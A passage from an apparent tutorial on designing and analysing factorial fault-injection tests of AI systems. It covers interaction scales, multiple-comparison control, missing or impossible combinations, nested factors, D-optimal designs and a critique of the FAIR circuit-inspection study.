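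The interaction β₃ is in log-odds, so its sign may differ from that of the interaction in percentage points, as Data Colada warns in a post on logit regressions. For the agent with slow and faulty tools, the interaction is −5 points but +0.16 in log-odds. To get the interaction in points, a tester can use the fitted model to predict each task's pass rate in all four scenarios, average the predictions within each scenario, and calculate the interaction from the four averages.

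### Significant in one condition but not in the other

Testers sometimes mistakenly conclude that two hazards interact because the first has a significant effect only when the second is present, or only when it is absent. Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many small studies report interactions.

McNemar's test, a common way to compare two scenarios on the same tasks, uses only the tasks whose result changes. If a hazard makes no difference, each of those tasks is as likely to change from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

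Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. When its tools respond quickly, tool errors make 14 tasks fail that had passed and 4 pass that had failed, a net loss of 10 points. When the tools respond slowly, the counts are 13 and 5, a net loss of 8 points. The interaction is therefore 2 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the changes in the two comparisons are unrelated. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.03 for fast tools and *p* = 0.10 for slow ones, but the fact that only the first effect is significant doesn't show that the two effects differ.

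Testers can also make the opposite mistake and miss an interaction because both effects are significant. Noise significantly lowers the classifier's accuracy whether or not sensors have failed, but by 10 points in one case and 35 in the other. To test for an interaction, the tester has to estimate the difference between the two effects and give an interval for that difference.

### Testing many effects at once

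A full factorial test of five two-level hazards has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 effects: 5 main effects, 10 interactions of two hazards, 10 of three, 5 of four and 1 of all five. If none is real and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 31 × 0.05, or about 1.6. The chance of at least one is about 80% if the tests are independent. Estimates that share a noisy baseline may also have correlated errors, as in the test of code prompts.

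The simplest protection is to choose a few comparisons before the runs begin and treat everything else as exploratory. Xu's plan listed 44 comparisons in six families and specified Holm's method within each. For *m* comparisons, the smallest *p*-value must be at most 0.05/*m*, the next at most 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the family at or below 5%. Missing data can leave the procedure incomplete. Where Xu could not observe every comparison in a family, the paper reports counts and intervals for the rest without adjusted *p*-values.

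Stricter control of false positives requires more data. For experiments on racial discrimination in access to justice, *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) calculates the sample needed to detect two main effects and their interaction with 80% power. The required sample is 720 if each effect has its own 5% error rate, and 1,056 if a single 5% rate covers the whole experiment. Simple corrections can also be stricter than necessary when all the scenarios use the same tasks, because the results are correlated. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation by resampling.

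For exploratory work, a tester may accept a few false alarms as long as most of the reported effects are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. To control this rate at level *q*, the tester sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times *q*/*m*, and reports that effect along with all those that have smaller *p*-values. Suppose the five smallest of 31 *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are larger than 0.1. With *q* = 10%, the first five limits are 0.0032, 0.0065, 0.0097, 0.0129 and 0.0161, so the tester reports four effects. With Holm's method, the tester would report only one. The four are good candidates for a second test on new tasks.

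### Half-normal plots and Lenth's method

If a tester has only one score per scenario, for example from a single long simulation, they can't estimate the noise from repeats. They can estimate it from the small effects instead. This relies on *effect sparsity*, the assumption that only a few effects are real and the rest are noise.

Cuthbert Daniel introduced the half-normal plot for this purpose in 1959. The tester calculates all the effects with −1/+1 codes, ignores their signs and sorts them by size. The tester then plots each effect against the size typical for its rank if all the effects were random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Effects that are only noise fall close to a straight line through the origin, and real ones rise above the line at the right-hand end. Judging which points are off the line takes some practice, especially with few effects.

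Russell Lenth published a numerical version in 1989. It starts with a rough estimate of the noise, 1.5 times the median absolute effect. It then drops every effect larger than 2.5 times this estimate and calculates 1.5 times the median of the rest, which Lenth called the pseudo standard error. Multiplying the pseudo standard error by a value from the *t* distribution with *m*/3 degrees of freedom gives a margin of error.

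Suppose the median of 31 absolute effects is 1.2 points. The rough estimate is 1.8, so the tester drops effects above 4.5. If the median of the remaining effects is 1.0, the pseudo standard error is 1.5 and the margin is 1.5 × 2.22, or about 3.3 points. A stricter margin that allows for all 31 comparisons is about 6.3 points.

Both methods fail when many effects are real. The classifier's seven effects have absolute sizes of 1, 5, 5, 5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5. The median is 5, none of the effects is large enough to drop, and the pseudo standard error is 7.5. With so few effects the *t* value is 3.76, so the margin is 28 points, which none of the effects exceeds. Yet all seven are real, because the example contains no noise. Tests with many tasks need neither method, because the noise can be estimated from the differences between tasks.

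### Where heredity can hide a dangerous combination

Experimenters also use the *heredity principle* to decide which interactions to treat as real. Under the strong form, an interaction matters only if all its factors have sizeable main effects, while the weak form requires this of only one factor. The principle reduces false alarms, but it is a generalisation from past experiments and does not hold for some systems.

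Suppose a system matches readings from two sensors by their time stamps. If only one clock runs late, the readings no longer match and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If both run late by the same amount, the readings still match and accuracy stays at 90%. Each fault lowers accuracy by 30 points when the other is absent and raises it by 30 when the other is present, so both main effects are zero and the whole result is interaction. A tester who applied heredity would discard the interaction and conclude that late clocks are harmless.

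If two faults do damage only together, as can happen in a system with a backup, both still have main effects, so a tester following the heredity principle would keep their interaction. But a tester who judged each fault by its effect on an otherwise clean system would discard the interaction.

Strong heredity would also fail in the main example. Shifted inputs have a main effect of only −1, so the tester would drop all their interactions and predict 57% accuracy for failed sensors with noise on both normal and shifted inputs. The actual accuracy is 50% on normal inputs and 64% on shifted ones.

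Researchers who design health interventions have moved away from this kind of screening. Walwyn and colleagues describe a well-known framework that used to select components by their main effects and then reconsider them in light of their interactions, but now recommends comparing the expected outcomes of all the combinations. The equivalent in a safety test is to examine the worst scenarios directly, whatever the main effects. The lowest of 32 noisy scores is likely to be low partly by bad luck, so the tester should rerun that scenario on new tasks before reporting how low it scores.

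### CAFE: a factorial test with known answers

*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for factorial tests of systems built from several AI components. The user lists the alternatives for each component, and the software runs every combination, collects ratings from a language model and from people, and fits a statistical model. The factors are design choices, but the analysis would be the same for faults.

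To check the software, Lukassen and colleagues built a question-answering system in which they knew some of the answers in advance. It had three factors:

- Retrieval: no documents, the two best matches from a search, or two documents that a language model picked from the top twelve.
- Model: gemma3-4b, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, from smallest to largest.
- A final step, on or off, that returned the answer unchanged either way and so could have no effect.

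Each of the 18 combinations answered the same 50 questions, each requiring facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each of the 900 answers with the correct one and scored it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right).

These scores are ordered categories, so CAFE uses a cumulative link mixed model:

log-odds of a score of *q* or lower = θ_*q* − (effects of the components and their pairs + *u*).

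The thresholds θ₀ and θ₁ separate the three scores, so the step from 0 to 1 need not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. The term *u* is a random intercept for each question. CAFE also fits a linear model to rank the components by how much of the variation each explains.

The software found the expected pattern. Average scores rose from 0.75 without documents to 1.48 with a simple search and 1.71 with the language model's selection. The dummy step had no significant effect (*p* = 0.68). There was also a significant interaction between retrieval and model (*p* = 0.002):

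| Retrieval | gemma3-4b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Simple search | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Language model's selection | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

The largest model outscored the smallest by 0.77 without documents and by 0.19 with the best retrieval. Scores can't exceed 2, so a ceiling might explain some of this narrowing. But on the log-odds scale, the largest model's advantage was also significantly greater without documents than with a simple search (*p* = 0.0006), so the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation.

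The *p*-values may be unreliable. According to CAFE's output, the linear model could not estimate the random intercept, so the software used an analysis that treats the 899 usable scores as independent. The output also includes a warning that the *p*-values are unstable. The ordinal model has a random intercept but no random slopes. Because the dummy step did nothing, each question in effect had two attempts at every combination of retrieval and model, and Barr found too many false alarms in this kind of design. Calculating the interaction for each question and resampling the 50 questions would be a useful check.

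Lukassen and colleagues tested for false alarms by shuffling all the scores among the answers 500 times. CAFE then flagged effects 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. However, shuffling breaks the link between answers to the same question, so this check can't detect false alarms that arise from that link. Randomly reversing the sign of each question's interaction would preserve the link.

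To see whether the best combination would also do well on other questions, the researchers repeatedly split the 50 questions into random halves and ranked the 18 combinations on each half. The two halves' rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, and differed mainly among the top few combinations, whose scores were nearly tied.

### When a language model does the scoring

An automated judge can create an interaction even if it agrees well with people. Write *b* for the judge's average error in a scenario. The error in the estimated interaction is then

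*b*(AB) − *b*(A) − *b*(B) + *b*(clean).

If a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the errors cancel when the interaction is calculated. They also cancel if each hazard changes the judge's error by a fixed amount, regardless of whether the other hazard is present. But suppose the judge overrates long answers, and hazards A and B together make an agent write far more than either does alone. If the judge overrates the answers by 0 points with neither hazard, 2 with A, 3 with B and 15 with both, it adds 10 points to the interaction.

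Measures of overall agreement may not reveal a judge's bias. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores often showed differences that did not exist. For most agreement measures on a five-point rating scale, the risk of this error was highest at values between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. Bias can also hide a real difference. In a constructed example, scores from a judge with an agreement of 0.83 showed no difference between two writing styles because the judge favoured longer answers. After correction, the shorter style scored 1.43 points higher on a 25-point scale.

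The correction, called prediction-powered inference, uses human scores for a random sample of tasks to estimate the judge's error. In the simplest version for an interaction, people score each sampled task in all four scenarios. The tester calculates the human interaction minus the judge's interaction, averaged over the sample, and adds it to the judge's interaction over all the tasks. For example, if the judge's interaction is −15 points over all the tasks, and on the sample the human interaction is −24 and the judge's is −18, the corrected estimate is −15 + (−24 + 18) = −21. The interval must include the uncertainty from the human sample. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores in each condition.

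Lukassen and colleagues had two experts rescore 61 of the 900 answers without seeing the judge's scores. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.91 and with the judge at 0.95 and 0.89. They note that comparing an answer with a known correct one is relatively easy, and that agreement would probably be lower for qualities such as tone. The sample averages only about three answers for each of the 18 combinations, too few to show whether the judge favoured some combinations over others.

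## What should be done with combinations that cannot be run or that always fail?

Every combination in the invented table has a score, but in a real test some combinations may be impossible to create, too dangerous to run or meaningless, and others may stop the system completely. Werling and colleagues review every planned experiment on the car for combinations that make no sense, such as rain in a tunnel, and for risks to the people running the test.

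| Situation | Example | What the tester has |
|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | Noisy readings when every sensor is disconnected | A gap, with no true value behind it |
| Unsafe or forbidden | Failed brakes with a real person in the road | A gap, with an unknown value behind it |
| Precondition missing on some tasks | A failed payment in a task without payments | A gap for those tasks |
| Meaningful only when another factor is on (nesting) | The length of a delay when there is no delay | A duplicate of another scenario |
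| Total failure | A broken computer that stops every prediction | A result |

How to handle a missing combination depends on why it is missing. Sensors that are all disconnected cannot produce noisy readings, so a test that omits this combination loses nothing. A combination that is too dangerous to test may still occur in use, so the tester should try to run it in a simulator instead. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, distinguish hard constraints, which prevent a test from running, from soft ones, which testers impose because they think a combination is not worth testing. They warn that too many constraints can exclude combinations that would have revealed a failure. Too few let in invalid tests, whose results can be hard to tell from real failures.

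The missing combinations can also differ from task to task. Lia and Dipta, for example, left a hazard out of any BACKDROP task that lacked its precondition and recorded why. The safest factorial analysis uses only tasks where every hazard can be injected, and its results apply only to such tasks. If too few remain, the tester can estimate each interaction from the tasks where both of its hazards can be injected. The estimates then come from different sets of tasks, so two interactions may differ because of the tasks used to estimate them.

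### One missing scenario

Suppose the tester of the invented classifier cannot run ABC, the scenario with all three hazards. The other seven results still give each hazard's effect on a clean system and each pair's interaction when the third hazard is absent. They don't give the three-way interaction, because its formula includes the missing score:

ABC − 50 − 79 − 74 + 85 + 80 + 84 − 90 = ABC − 44.

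Assuming that the three-way interaction is zero therefore means predicting 44%, the figure that earlier proved 20 points too low.

The tester can set limits on the effects without any such assumption. Accuracy must be between 0% and 100%, so the three-way interaction must be between −44 and +56 points, a range too wide to be useful. The main effect of failed sensors is less uncertain, because the tester knows three of the four simple effects in the average (−5, −30 and −5). It must be between −28.5 and −3.5 points, so failed sensors reduce accuracy on average, whatever would have happened in ABC.

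Two common shortcuts are to average the remaining rows and to enter zero for the missing score. The table shows how each affects the results for shifted inputs.

| Treatment of ABC | Main effect of shifted inputs (points) | Three-way interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the actual score, 64 | −1 | +20 |
| Assume no three-way interaction, which gives 44 | −6 | 0 |
| Drop the row and average the rest | +2.75 | None |
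| Enter 0 | −17 | −44 |

Dropping the row makes shifted inputs look helpful, although they lower the score by 6 points in each of the three comparisons that the tester can still make. This happens because the average without shifted inputs includes AB, the worst scenario, but AB's counterpart with shifted inputs is missing. Entering a zero is worse, because it records a total failure for a scenario that nobody ran.

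Stat-Ease's *Creating a Design*, a guide for users of experimental-design software, says an experimenter might treat a single impossible run as missing data. This does less harm in a larger test. With five two-level hazards, a tester missing one of the 32 scenarios can still estimate everything else by assuming that the five-way interaction is zero, which is usually much safer than the assumption above.

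### Two hazards that cannot coexist

Now suppose that failed sensors and noise can never occur together. Scenarios AB and ABC are then impossible, so the classifier has no accuracy in them. This leaves the interaction of A and B and the three-way interaction undefined rather than unknown.

The tester can recast the two hazards as one factor, "sensor problem", with the levels none, failure and noise. Crossing it with shifted inputs gives a complete 3 × 2 design:

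| Sensor problem | Accuracy on normal inputs (%) | Accuracy on shifted inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 |
| Failure | 85 | 79 |
| Noise | 80 | 74 |

Shifted inputs cause a loss of 6 points in every row, so they do not interact with the sensor problem. Stat-Ease also recommends combining factors this way, and notes that the experimenter can then no longer estimate the interaction between them. Alternatively, the tester can split the design into two complete tables, one crossing failure with shifted inputs and the other crossing noise with shifted inputs. Wu and colleagues report that both methods work well when the constraints are few and simple, but usually need manual work and tend to produce larger sets of tests than other methods.

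Merging two hazards can hide a danger if they can occur together in use. The six scores above are perfectly additive, but in the original table the classifier falls to 50% when failed sensors and noise occur together. If a tester merged the hazards because running both was unsafe, the resulting table would be complete but would not show that drop.

### Nested factors

A factor is *nested* in another if its levels mean something only when the other factor is on. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the colour of underlining in a word processor has no meaning when underlining is off. In a fault-injection test, one factor might be whether tool responses are late, and another whether the delays are constant or intermittent.

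Suppose an agent passes 90% of its tasks without delays, 80% with constant delays and 70% with intermittent ones. A tester who crosses the two factors gets four scenarios, but two of them are the same undelayed system:

| | "Constant" (%) | "Intermittent" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 90 | 90 |
| Delays | 80 | 70 |

Switching from constant to intermittent delays now seems to cause an average loss of only 5 points, and the two factors seem to have an interaction of −10. Both figures come from counting the undelayed system twice. The tester should instead use one factor with three levels (none, constant and intermittent) and compare the two patterns only where there are delays, which gives the correct loss of 10 points. Crossing this factor with tool errors takes six scenarios instead of eight. If the software requires a value for every factor, the tester can add an empty value for the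 delay pattern and use it only when delays are off.

### Checking which effects remain estimable

An effect is *estimable* if the tester can calculate it as a weighted sum of scores from scenarios that ran, given the terms in the statistical model. For a small test, the tester can check this by writing out the formula for the effect and looking for scenarios that didn't run. If the formula includes one, the tester can replace its score only by making an assumption about the statistical model.

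In larger tests, the tester has to calculate whether an effect is estimable. The tester makes a matrix with one row for each scenario that ran and one column for each coefficient in the model, then adds the desired effect as an extra row of weights. If this row increases the matrix's rank, which is its number of linearly independent rows, the effect isn't estimable. For instance, when failed sensors and noise cannot coexist, the AB column contains only zeros under 0/1 codes, so the data cannot determine its coefficient.

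Some software does this check automatically. The R package emmeans calculates averages from fitted models and flags those that the data can't support. Its documentation notes that removing interactions from the model may make more averages estimable, but warns against removing terms that the model needs to fit well. *Empty Cells*, in *SAS for Linear Models*, cautions that analyses with missing combinations often give results of questionable value, and that no software package has a solution that is best for every case.

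Software may also drop an effect without stopping the analysis. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Movidi and Russell (2025) tested an AI system that answers students' questions about their degrees. The system could draw on the web or on university documents, with or without a role prompt. It could also use the student's own record when searching the documents, when writing the answer, or both. Personalized document search is nested because it is possible only when the system uses the documents. They also left out the one planned configuration that combined web search with personalization, to avoid privacy concerns.

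Without that configuration, Movidi and Russell couldn't estimate whether personalization helps more with documents than with the web. They list an interaction between knowledge source and personalization, but all the configurations in that comparison use university documents, so it compares two ways of personalizing an answer. The statistical software also dropped the main effect of retrieving documents as non-estimable. Documents and the web could still be compared directly without personalization, because both web configurations had a counterpart that differed only in using documents. Movidi and Russell report the dropped effect in a table caption, so readers can at least see that it is missing.

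Constraints can also prevent a tester from distinguishing two explanations for a failure. Suppose shifted inputs occur only when there is noise. Every permitted test that combines failed sensors with shifted inputs then also includes noise. If failed sensors and noise together already make the system fail, no permitted test can show whether failed sensors and shifted inputs would too. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) formally defines such cases so that testers can identify them in advance.

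### Choosing the best scenarios from those that can run

When constraints rule out the standard designs, a computer can search the permitted scenarios for a good subset. The usual criterion is *D-optimality*. NCSS's *D Optimal Designs* describes three steps: choose a model, list the candidate scenarios, and select the subset that maximizes the determinant of X′X. X is the matrix from the estimability check, with one row for each run, and X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. A larger determinant means that the runs give more information about the coefficients as a group. In a linear model with equal noise in every run, it also means a smaller joint confidence region for the coefficients.

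Suppose the tester of the classifier can afford only four scenarios, cannot run ABC, and assumes that there are no interactions. The model then has four coefficients, one for the overall average and one for each hazard. With −1/+1 codes, the row of X for scenario A is (1, +1, −1, −1). Here are three possible plans:

| Scenarios | Determinant of X′X |
|---|---|
| Clean, AB, AC, BC | 256 |
| Clean, A, B, C | 64 |
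| Clean, A, C, AC | 0 |

The D-optimal plan consists of the clean run and runs AB, AC and BC. Its confidence region has half the volume of the region for the one-at-a-time plan in the second row, because the volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. The last plan never includes noise, so the effect of noise cannot be estimated and the determinant is zero.

If failed sensors and noise cannot coexist, the tester cannot run AB either. The highest possible determinant is then 64, and 12 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six remaining scenarios reach it. The one-at-a-time plan is one of the 12, so under this constraint it is as good as any other set of four by this measure.

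However, the scenarios clean, AB, AC and BC earlier gave shifted inputs an effect of +6.5 points, although their main effect is −1. The search finds the most precise plan for the specified model, which wrongly omits the interactions. If the tester adds all three pairwise interactions, the model has seven coefficients and needs all seven permitted scenarios.

ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* works through a larger case, with five two-level factors and enough samples for 11 of the 32 combinations. Safety rules out setting all five factors high at once, and the engineers want one particular combination in the plan. Their model has seven coefficients: the overall average, the five main effects and one pairwise interaction. With so few runs, they must assume that the other nine pairwise interactions and all interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

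Pass-or-fail outcomes add a difficulty, because the information from a run depends on the unknown pass rate. In a logistic model, a scenario that almost always passes or almost always fails gives little information about the coefficients. The best plan therefore depends on the coefficients that the test is meant to estimate. *Expected Weighted D-optimal Designs for Experiments with Mixed Factors* (Lin, Huang and Yang, 2026) averages the information over many plausible sets of coefficients before maximizing the determinant. These sets come from refitting the model to resampled pilot data or from prior beliefs. One example is a copier's paper feeder with eight discrete factors. They have 2,916 combinations, but the search considers only the 18 that earlier experimenters had used.

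### Covering arrays with forbidden combinations

A *constrained covering array* is a covering array for tests with constraints. It contains only permitted scenarios and covers every permitted combination of levels of any *t* factors.

Deleting the forbidden scenarios from an ordinary covering array can leave permitted pairs untested. In the six-scenario array for ten hazards shown earlier, suppose that hazards 1 and 2 cannot coexist. Scenarios 2 and 3 contain both, so they cannot run. The four remaining scenarios omit eight permitted pairs: 1 and 3, 1 and 6, 1 and 9, 2 and 3, 2 and 5, 2 and 8, 3 and 4, and 3 and 7. The tester may believe that these pairs were covered because the original plan included them.

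Constraints can also combine to rule out combinations that nobody listed. If failed sensors cannot coexist with noise, and shifted inputs occur only with noise, then failed sensors cannot coexist with shifted inputs. A test generator that doesn't account for this may search for a scenario that cannot exist. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015) added a method for handling forbidden combinations to the test generator ACTS. On 35 systems, it was faster than the constraint solving in another tool, PICT, and for some large systems it was up to 100 times as fast.

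Constraints can make a covering array smaller or larger. They leave fewer combinations to cover, but also fewer scenarios that cover many of them at once. Many generators could not handle constraints when Wu and colleagues surveyed the field, and only 32% of the studies on generating such tests up to 2018 had taken constraints into account.

### When a hazard always causes total failure

Suppose a fourth hazard, D, is a broken computer that stops the classifier from answering. If an unanswered case counts as wrong, accuracy is 0% with D alone and 0% with D and noise. The interaction of the two is

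0 − 80 − 0 + 90 = +10.

The plus sign suggests that D protects the classifier from noise, but it is only a floor effect.

D distorts the other effects in the same way. Accuracy is zero in all eight scenarios with D, so the formula for all 16 scenarios is

accuracy = (90 − 5A − 10B − 6C − 25AB + 20ABC)(1 − D).

Multiplying this out gives D an interaction of +5 with failed sensors, +10 with noise and +6 with shifted inputs, which are the ordinary losses with their signs reversed. It also gives a three-way interaction of +25 for A, B and D, which could be misread as evidence that breaking the computer fixes the worst combination in the table. With −1/+1 codes, the main effects of the other hazards are halved, because half of the comparisons are now between two zeros. The main effect of failed sensors, for example, shrinks from −12.5 to −6.25 points.

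Multiplying the surviving shares correctly predicts 0% for D with noise, so the false interaction disappears on that scale. On the odds scale, however, the odds ratio for noise when D is present is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and logistic regression has no finite estimate for the effect of D.

The tester should report that D stopped the classifier in every scenario, then analyse the other three hazards in the eight scenarios without it. *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* leaves out node and communication failures because any amount of either stopped the system. If a milder level of D exists, such as a computer that drops one request in ten, the tester can use that instead, but the results then apply only to the partial fault.

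Before concluding that a hazard is always fatal, the tester should confirm that the system failed, rather than the injector or the scoring software. Even then, 20 failures in 20 runs do not prove that failure is certain. Werling and colleagues estimate the probability of failure as (failures + 1)/(runs + 2), which here gives 21/22, or about 95%.

### Separating completion from quality

Many hazards stop only some of the runs. The tester can then compare how often the system produces an answer in each scenario and, separately, how good those answers are. Werling and colleagues similarly model outright sensor failures, such as missing an object, separately from ordinary errors. They treat an extreme error as a failure when that is a reasonable precaution, but they do not count every late detection as a failure, because a car that brakes late may still avoid an obstacle or hit it at a lower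 speed.

The comparison of quality can be biased because the hazards affect which runs finish. In another invented example, the classifier gets 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. On clean data it is right on 100% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, and noise lowers these figures to 95% and 65%. A memory shortage, E, crashes it on 40 of the hard cases but doesn't affect its accuracy on the rest. The 10 hard cases that still finish are typical of the hard group.

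| Scenario | Cases completed (%) | Correct among completed cases (%) | Correct among all cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Noise (B) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory shortage (E) | 60 | 96.7 | 58 |
| Both (BE) | 60 | 90 | 54 |

The memory shortage removes most of the hard cases from the comparison, so among completed cases it falsely appears to raise accuracy from 90% to 96.7% and to protect against noise. Noise lowers accuracy by 10 points without the shortage and 6.7 with it, for an interaction of +3.3. Within each type of case, however, the shortage doesn't change the effect of noise, which lowers accuracy by 5 points on easy cases and 15 on hard ones.

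In this example the same cases crash every time, so the tester can compare all four scenarios on the 60 cases that always finish. Accuracy on these cases is 96.7% with clean data, 90% with noise, 96.7% with the shortage and 90% with both, so the interaction is zero. This result applies only to cases that finish despite the shortage. As with exposure to faults, matching is less reliable if crashes vary from run to run.

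The last column avoids this selection by counting every crash as a wrong answer. Its interaction of +6 points comes from overlap between the hazards, not protection. This column should be the main result if a missing answer is as harmful as a wrong one. A missing answer may be less harmful in a factory, where an operator will notice a missing label but might act on a false one. The tester should then report completion and quality separately.

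### What to report about each exclusion

For every combination left out, readers need to know which of the five situations applied, how the tester established it, how many tasks were affected, and whether the tester decided to exclude it before or after seeing any results. If the decision came afterwards, the tester should run a second analysis that includes the excluded data, to show how much the exclusion changed the conclusions. If the system always failed, the tester should give the number of runs and the evidence that the fault reached the system.

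The tester should also list the effects that can no longer be estimated and any assumptions made in their place. A sentence such as "We set the three-way interaction to zero because we could not run ABC" is enough for a reader to judge the 44% prediction.

Finally, the tester should state whether the combination can occur in use and, if possible, how often. For the classifier, an entry might read: "We did not test failed sensors together with noise, because a wrong label could have damaged the motor. If the two hazards are independent, they will coincide for about 22 hours a year. We have no estimate of accuracy during those hours."

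## What has a full factorial test of an industrial AI system shown?

In *FAIR*, Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of seven hazards in an AI system that checks the quality of printed circuits. Later that year, a team including one of these researchers reanalysed the results using a regression method that is less affected by outliers. The test produced a tool that can usually identify which hazard is present. Neither team published estimates of how much each hazard lowers performance or how any two hazards interact.

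### The testbed

Aerosol jet printers make electronic circuits by spraying a fine mist of ink. Zeng and colleagues began with 95 samples from a real printing process. Each sample has six variables measured over time (two gas flows, a current, the nozzle's two coordinates and its vibration) and a label of conforming or nonconforming, based on the circuit's electrical resistance. They added four artificial variables with almost no predictive value, making ten inputs.

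They then simulated five printers. They trained a neural network on the real samples, choosing the best of 128 configurations, and altered its last layer in five ways, one for each printer. To get more data, they distorted the original samples, for example by stretching them in time, and used the five altered networks to decide the correct labels. Finally, they trained new classifiers on these data and installed the best three for each printer. The classifiers ran on a cloud server and on five fog nodes, which are small computers near the machines.

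The correct labels for the new samples therefore come from neural networks, not from measured circuits. A high score shows that one network can reproduce another's outputs, which may be easier than predicting the quality of a real circuit.

The first three hazards in the test are the ones in the invented example:

| Hazard | Levels | How the testers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sensors | 0%, 10% or 20% of inputs | Replace the signal with a constant or a steady trend |
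| Noise | Two signal-to-noise ratios | Add random noise |
| Shifted inputs | None, low or high | Mix in data from a different distribution |
| Class imbalance | 40/60, 25/75 or 10/90 nonconforming to conforming | Add conforming samples |
| Frozen classifiers | 0, 1 or 2 of 3 | Give every circuit the same label and double the computing time |
| Failed nodes | 0, 1 or 2 | Disable fog nodes |
| Disrupted channels | 0, 1 or 2 of 5 | Flood nodes with uploads and downloads |

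One hazard has two levels and six have three, which makes 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 scenarios. The system performed five tasks in each scenario, or 7,290 in total. Each task was to label one batch of data from one printer. Because hazards are rare in real factories, Zeng and colleagues applied them to at most two of the five tasks, so at least 60% of all tasks had no hazard.

Two of the hazards are hard to interpret. Four of the ten inputs are nearly useless, so a failed sensor may do no damage. If the testers chose sensors at random, a single failure would affect one of those four inputs 40% of the time.

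Class imbalance changes the outcome measure itself. The main score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real problems found. Suppose a classifier always catches 80% of nonconforming circuits and wrongly rejects 10% of conforming ones. In a batch with 40 nonconforming and 60 conforming circuits, it catches 32, misses 8 and wrongly rejects 6, so its F1 score for finding nonconforming circuits is

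2 × 32/(2 × 32 + 6 + 8) = 0.82.

In a batch with 10 nonconforming and 90 conforming circuits, the score is 0.59, although the classifier is no worse at judging either kind. An analyst could mistake this difference for damage to the classifier.

### Diagnosing the cause

Zeng and colleagues used the results to train a model that identifies which hazards are present. Its inputs are the classifiers' scores on a task and a log of the computer's activity, including processor use, temperature, memory and network traffic. The model compresses each source into 16 numbers. A separate "attention head" for each hazard learns which of the 32 numbers matter for that hazard, and a small network then predicts whether the hazard is present, but not how severe it is.

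The table gives F1 scores for these diagnoses, alongside a version with one shared attention head and two standard methods based on decision trees.

| Hazard | Separate heads | One shared head | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensors | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Shifted inputs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Class imbalance | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
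| Frozen classifiers | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Zeng and colleagues write that their model was best for four of the five hazards. With scores rounded to two decimal places, it was the sole best for failed sensors and noise, and tied for best for shifted inputs and frozen classifiers. It beat the tree-based methods most clearly on failed sensors and shifted inputs. Noise was the hardest hazard for it to recognise, and XGBoost recognised noise almost as well.

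The researchers handled failed nodes and disrupted channels separately. Tasks affected by either could not finish, so missing scores were already enough to identify a network problem. The two tree-based methods then distinguished failed nodes from disrupted channels with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.92.

These scores come from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. All the data come from the same 95 samples, so the scores may not carry over to a new factory. The scores are also averaged over all the combinations, so they don't show whether one hazard makes another harder to recognise, for example whether the model still detects a failed sensor when the readings are noisy. A factorial test is well suited to showing this, but Zeng and colleagues do not report the comparison.

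### Restoring performance

Zeng and colleagues demonstrate two ways the system can respond once the model has identified a hazard, with one example of each. When printer 1 supplied bad data, they substituted clean data from printer 5, which had the most similar model. When classifiers froze, they replaced the frozen classifiers with printer 3's.

| | Bad data | Frozen classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the failure (seconds) | 665 | 711 |
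| Average F1 during the failure | 0.598 | 0.759 |
| Performance afterwards, as a share of performance before | 82% | 90% |

The researchers count a failure as lasting from when F1 falls below an acceptable level, here 0.75, until it returns to that level. If the same threshold applied to both examples, F1 could not average 0.759 during a failure. Perhaps the interval included part of the recovered task.

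The first response also has a practical problem, because clean data from printer 5 describe only the circuits made there. A good score on those data doesn't show whether the system can judge circuits from printer 1, which still has bad sensors. Most tasks in the test were clean anyway, so performance might have recovered on the next task without any response. A matched run with no substitution would have shown how much the response contributed.

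Zeng and colleagues say that the cloud server responds to a network failure by moving the affected task to a working node, but they do not demonstrate this.

### Two accounts of the network failures

The reanalysis team removed two network hazards, failed nodes and disrupted channels, from the data, reasoning that any non-zero level of either made the whole system fail. This left five hazards and 2 × 3⁴ = 162 combinations. The other 1,296 scenarios, eight-ninths of the design, contained at least one of the two removed hazards. A small pilot of each hazard alone could have revealed these failures before the testers combined the hazards.

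Zeng and colleagues describe a less drastic failure, in which the affected task cannot finish but the cloud server can give it to another node. The system has six places to run a task, so losing one or two fog nodes should leave at least four. If the server assigned tasks at random and never moved them, one task in six would land on a failed node after one failure, and one in three after two.

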